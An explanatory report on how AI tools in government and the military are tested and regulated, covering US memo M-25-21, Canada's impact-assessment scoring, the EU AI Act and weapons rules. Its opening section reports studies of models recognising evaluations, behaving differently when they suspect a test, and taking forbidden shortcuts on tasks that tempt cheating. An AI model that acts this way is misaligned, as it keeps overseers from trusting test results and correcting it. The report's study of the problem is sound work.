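A language model may behave differently in a test than in real use, unlike a fraud score calculated by a fixed formula. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before deployment less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since reported that in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技.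 AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that allow overseers to catch bad behaviour are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit, which looked inside the model for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The audit found these signs in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

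A test can make a model look worse than it does in real work, as well as better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests at OpenAI and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true aim changed its results substantially, and telling it a false aim changed them substantially in the opposite direction.

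A small experiment on an Anthropic model seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line identifying it as part of "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The line cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34 to 7 per cent, but hardly changed the share for the earlier Fable 5.1 (from 57 to 53 per cent). peralice calls the work very tentative. The two results may be compatible, because the added line revealed that the task was a test and also hinted at what it measured.

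These studies cover AI agents doing long tasks, so they don't show that a model explaining why a benefits claim was marked reads payslips more carefully when it suspects a test. The office can still remove obvious clues, such as a claimant called "Test Person 14" or round incomes, and the silent run helps because its claims are real. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring in real use and audits by people who try to provoke bad behaviour. The benefits office could monitor its own tool by having auditors recheck a random sample of live claims every month. If the tool wrongly marked 5 per cent of sound claims in the silent run but 9 per cent in the later samples, the office should trust the later figure.

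## What must agencies and armed forces check before they deploy?

Few rules would make a benefits office run all of these tests. The main civil rules in the United States, Canada and the European Union require an assessment of tools that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, but they leave most of the measuring to the agency. The strictest military rules concentrate on weapons, so they often don't cover software that only recommends a target to an officer. Under both civil and military rules, the organisation that makes or wants to use a tool usually decides first whether the rules cover it.

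### The American rule for high-impact AI

In April 2025, the US budget office, which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). The memo sets extra duties for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety. Some uses count as high-impact by default, including biometric identification and decisions about federal jobs. An official who thinks that a particular use in these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing.

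Before deploying a high-impact tool, an agency must test it under realistic conditions. If the vendor will not share the model, staff can send it queries and study the outputs. The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the tool's expected benefit with the existing process and covers data quality, costs, and the effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. After that, the agency must monitor the tool, train its operators, and give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal.

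These duties would lead the benefits office to compare the tool with its caseworkers, but they set no limit on wrongful holds and do not require anyone to plant errors. The required practices do not mention automation bias. They include plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination, whereas the Biden administration's memo, which M-25-21 replaced, separately required agencies to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

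Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt out where possible. A pilot can still do harm, as Amsterdam's did when its model sent real applicants to investigators. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously hinder critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. The memo does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies need not follow the practices for high-impact AI.

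### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the practices or stop using the tool. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply.

| Agency | What it reported or published |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and withdrew four uses from deployment |
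| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
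| Justice, Homeland Security, Health, Commerce, Transportation | No reply and no updated inventory |

Waivers were rare. The Energy Department had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though the tool did not need a review because the department classed it as not high-impact. The rarity of waivers is weak evidence that agencies were complying, because an agency that reclassifies a tool as not high-impact avoids all the requirements and has no waiver to renew.

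An agency can report no high-impact AI uses without having looked for them properly. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms, listed none in its inventory. But its inspector general found in September 2026 that it had no process for identifying them, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). The inventory also left out a pilot that looked for fraud in pandemic loans. Managers told the auditors that the pilot was not high-impact, even though its model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and the agency accepted all six of the audit's recommendations.

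The public may learn little from even a complete AI inventory. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) January 2026 inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But the entries give little detail about how well the immigration enforcement tools work. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the department has not met even the minimal standards set by the Trump administration. Both judgements can be right, because the auditors checked whether the required fields were there, and did so before the April deadline.

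### Who decides whether an output was the "principal basis"?

*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, told agencies in August 2026 that most AI uses in hiring are not high-impact, including those that help to evaluate applicants. The office reasoned that AI output is generally not the principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data and evaluates the logic before adopting the AI's work, because the official's own review then justifies the decision. The office's chief information officer wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected that the safeguards for high-impact uses don't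 apply when a tool strongly influences who gets a job without making the decision.

The test is reasonable if officials actually review the data themselves, but that takes time. If 500 people apply and each application takes ten minutes to read, an independent review takes about 83 hours. AI summaries save officials little time unless they skip reading the applications, in which case they are relying on the summaries. An agency could check for this by planting errors in some summaries and counting how often officials repeat them.

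Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, criticises DHS for using human review as a reason not to class its tools as high-risk. M-25-21 gives little support for that reason, because a use can be high-impact under the memo whether or not a person oversees the decision. The personnel office also accepts this, and bases its exemption on the quality of the official's review rather than the official's presence.

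DHS has also given itself a broader power to make exceptions. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's new AI directive, in effect since September 2026, lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance. A waiver must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy. But Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, says the officer can issue one without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without telling Congress or the public, and with no time limit. M-25-21's requirements for yearly renewal and publication should still apply when the officer waives one of that memo's practices, but they may not apply to a ban that exists only in the department's own directive.

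### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. Before launching such software, a federal department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire. It assigns risk points for answers about the project, the algorithm, the data and the people affected, and mitigation points for answers about consultation and safeguards.

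Let *R* be the share of the possible risk points that a tool receives, and *M* the share of the possible mitigation points. The final score is

*R* if *M* is below 80 per cent, and 0.85 × *R* if *M* is 80 per cent or more.

A score of up to 25 per cent puts the tool at level I, up to 50 per cent at level II, up to 75 per cent at level III, and anything higher at level IV.

Suppose a tool that scores benefit claims has a risk score of 58 per cent. If its safeguards earn 79 per cent of the mitigation points, the final score stays at 58 per cent, which is level III. A person must then make the final decision, and the head of the department must approve the tool. If one more safeguard raises that share to 81 per cent, the final score falls to 49.3 per cent, which is level II. The tool may then decide without direct human involvement, and the department head need not approve it. Any tool with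 a risk score between 50 and about 59 per cent can drop from level III to level II in the same way.

The mitigation questions are mostly about whether a department has a process, such as a documented way to test its data for bias, and don't cover what the test found. A department could therefore earn the deduction even if its test revealed a large gap between two groups. The directive also requires departments to test their data for unintended bias before launch, which reduces this risk, but it does not set a maximum gap.

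The scheme does have two advantages over the American memo. It imposes stricter duties on riskier tools instead of only separating high-impact uses from all others. Departments must also publish the results, so outsiders can challenge answers they doubt.

### The European Union's duties and their delay

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, which the Act calls automation bias, and override or stop them. The agency that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not set a minimum share of errors that these people must catch.

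The Act has a stronger rule for face searches and other remote biometric identification, requiring two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration and border control if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and a false match is most likely to lead to arrest or detention in those fields.

Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then notify a national regulator. The assessment resembles a threat model, but a body can complete it without measuring an error rate. Companies must examine their training data for possible bias.

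A listed system can be exempt from these duties if it does not materially influence decisions. But it always counts as high-risk if it profiles individuals, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them. A tool that scores people to help decide their benefits does this, so the duties would apply to a public body even if a caseworker reviewed the score.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and policing. Public authorities generally have until August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply, unless the design of those systems changes significantly. Until the duties apply, claimants depend mainly on data protection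 and equality law, including the SCHUFA ruling on scores that decision-makers rely on heavily.

| | United States (M-25-21) | Canada | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | AI that is a principal basis for decisions affecting rights or safety | Software that makes or supports administrative decisions | Listed high-risk uses |
| Safeguard against over-trust | Operator training and human oversight | Staff training; a person decides at levels III and IV | Design and training that let overseers notice and resist automation bias |
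| Check for bias | Effects on civil rights, with plans to reduce them | Tests of data for unintended bias | Examination of data for bias; rights assessment |
| Who signs | A named agency official | The department head at level III; the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, at level IV | The maker declares that the system complies |
| What the public sees | An inventory, with summaries of waivers | The results of the assessment | A database, but entries for policing and migration stay hidden |

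The EU's AI Act also allows exceptions. A national regulator can temporarily allow the use of a high-risk system before its maker has finished the compliance check, for reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### What public registers leave out

A public register lets people find out that a tool exists. The entry for Amsterdam's Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists the model's data sources, explains who reviews a flag, and names a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide, but links only to the first. City staff last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after the alderman stopped the project. The entry lists the tool as out of use, but still states that the model can judge applications better than a staff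 member and that the city will decide after the pilot whether the method is better. It doesn't include the pilot's results.

Britain requires central government departments to publish records of the algorithms they use in decisions affecting the public. Progress was slow at first. A parliamentary committee reported in March 2025 that the government had published only 33 records by January.

Even incomplete registers help outsiders check on agencies. Brookings could identify the 32 uses that American agencies had moved out of the stricter class only by matching register entries from two years. It could match only about 1,000 because many entries lacked a permanent identification number. Such checks would be much easier if each tool had a fixed number and its entry included its latest test results.

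### Political neutrality as a condition of purchase

In American rules on buying AI, "bias" now also means political slant. President Trump's July 2025 order on "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" sets two conditions for the language models that agencies buy, quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be neutral and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

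The budget office turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025 with memo M-26-04. Agencies must get vendor documents that explain how a model works and how people may use it, and users must be able to report outputs that break the rules. In October 2026 the Pentagon gave its buyers templates for meeting these requirements, including standard contract language they can adapt to the risk of each purchase. The guidance allows for differences in the information available, since a reseller may know much less about a model than its developer.

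Supporters of the order can point to a real problem. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as popes and America's founders, in its pictures. An official who asks for a summary of the evidence should not get one that favours any political party. AlgorithmWatch's small test with two German politicians suggests that slant could matter in government work.

Critics doubt that anybody can write "unbiased AI principles" into a contract. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US federal government, removed the phrase from most of its new AI clause, mandatory since 19 October 2026. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman saw the change as a sign that the requirement is technically and contractually unworkable. The clause now calls for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific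 inquiry and objectivity. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, warned that people will disagree about what that phrase means. An official could use it to reject a vendor only because its model gives unwelcome answers.

Companies have objected as well as civil-liberties groups. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that raised concerns about the earlier draft, including its "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Anex-Ries thought the shorter final version reduced the room for political misuse but did not eliminate it.

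The order would not have helped the people scored by Rotterdam's fraud model, because that model was not a language model. It might even discourage some work against discrimination. A developer who retrains a chatbot so that its advice no longer changes with an applicant's name could worry that a buyer will call this DEI. Agencies could reduce that worry by defining political slant and discrimination through tests. Testers would change only the political party named in a prompt to measure slant, and only the applicant's name to measure discrimination, then count how often the answer changes. This would give vendors a clearer target than a ban on ideology.

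### Rules for weapons, and for software that chooses targets

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test these weapons under realistic conditions and against opponents who adapt. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. This senior review is not required for operator-supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles, which would exempt many uses of systems like Patriot and Aegis. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the directive's requirements, except the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

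The directive concerns weapons. Maven can recommend a building and match it with a munition, but officers approve the strike and another system delivers the missile. The directive's senior review would therefore probably not have applied at Minab, even if Maven recommended the school, as anonymous sources told Bloomberg. The Pentagon has not disclosed what part AI played in that strike. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) explains that the House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would go further and extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that supports target development, the choice of munitions and recommendations to attack.

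The Pentagon's leaders want to adopt AI faster. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It aims to give staff new commercial models within 30 days of public release, and it creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, which include Directive 3000.09. It is unclear how the board's power fits with the deputy secretary's. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June the president directed the military and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI.

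Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936 in November 2024. It has a wider scope, covering AI throughout the ministry, from weapons to office software, so it also applies to tools that advise on targets. Each major part of the ministry names a senior officer responsible for its AI. Teams assess ethical risks throughout a project, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. One of JSP 936's five principles is to reduce bias and harm.

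Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires a legal review, in which the protocol's parties determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare". If it is not, a state can field the software without this review, although its officers must still take every feasible precaution in each attack. States rarely publish the reviews, so outsiders seldom know whether reviewers considered over-trust or unequal error rates.

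The clearest international text on over-trust is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which Kahn and colleagues quote. Under it, states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, but it is not binding, and training alone did not remove automation bias in the older experiments that Green cites. The United Nations draft on autonomous weapons also covers automation bias, but it is not binding either. JURIST reported that the November 2026 conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

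| | Covers software that only recommends targets | On over-trust and bias | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Not usually | Repeats a Pentagon principle of minimising unintended bias | Within the Pentagon |
| JSP 936 | Yes | Makes reducing bias and harm a principle | Within the British ministry |
| Article 36 review | Disputed | Does not mention either | On parties to the protocol |
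| Political Declaration | Yes | Asks states to address both | No |
| United Nations draft | No | Asks states to reduce both | No |

### Do assessments slow useful tools, or become paperwork?

Delaying a tool that works can do harm. Grimon and Mills found fewer child injuries when child-protection staff could see a risk score, so a year of paperwork could leave children less safe. Brookings describes a risk-averse culture in which even talented technologists choose conventional methods unless leaders support experiments. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that adding AI guidance to ordinary purchasing rules makes it hard for agencies and vendors to tell when in a purchase they should do the assessment.

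There is only limited evidence since April 2026 that M-25-21 blocks useful tools. Veterans Affairs kept 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four, or about 4 per cent. The Environmental Protection Agency kept a deployed use that did not yet meet every requirement, although the memo requires agencies to stop using such tools. These figures leave out tools that agencies delayed or never bought, so the memo's full effect could be larger. A survey of abandoned purchases would help to measure it.

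There is better evidence that assessments can become paperwork. The SBA reported no high-impact uses because it had no process for finding them. DHS's inventory satisfied auditors but gave readers little information about performance. Amsterdam assessed Smart Check's effects on data protection and human rights, scanned it for security problems and drew on an audit framework. These steps may have improved the design, but they did not reveal that the bias would reverse. The city learned that from the pilot, when officials counted wrong flags among real applicants.

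Agencies can also promise human oversight on a form without having enough people to provide it. An Agriculture Department technology official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). A rule could instead require agencies to report how many minutes each reviewer has per case and what share of planted errors the reviewers catch.

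Measurement also costs money. If 80 caseworkers each spend 20 hours on test files, the test takes 1,600 hours, or about a year's work for one full-time employee. A national agency can afford this for a tool that stops payments, but a small town may need to share results with others that use the same software. A tool that sorts office records could get by with a much lighter check. Canada's levels come closest to this approach, though they would work better if the score counted measured results as well as whether a process exists.

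Civil and military rules differ most after a serious failure. M-25-21 requires civil agencies to stop using a high-impact tool that does not meet its minimum practices. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* reports that no equivalent American rule automatically suspends a military system after grave harm to civilians. The article proposes that credible evidence of such harm should trigger a pause in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation of the system's part in the strike. It notes that the Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending military AI when its reliability or safety is in doubt.

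Commanders could object that a pause during a war would send staff back to slower methods, which also killed civilians when the records were wrong, as in Belgrade in 1999. A narrower pause would avoid part of this problem. After Minab, for example, the military could have stopped using Maven's recommendations for fixed sites near homes and schools until staff had checked each one against a current image, while still using Maven to track missile launchers.
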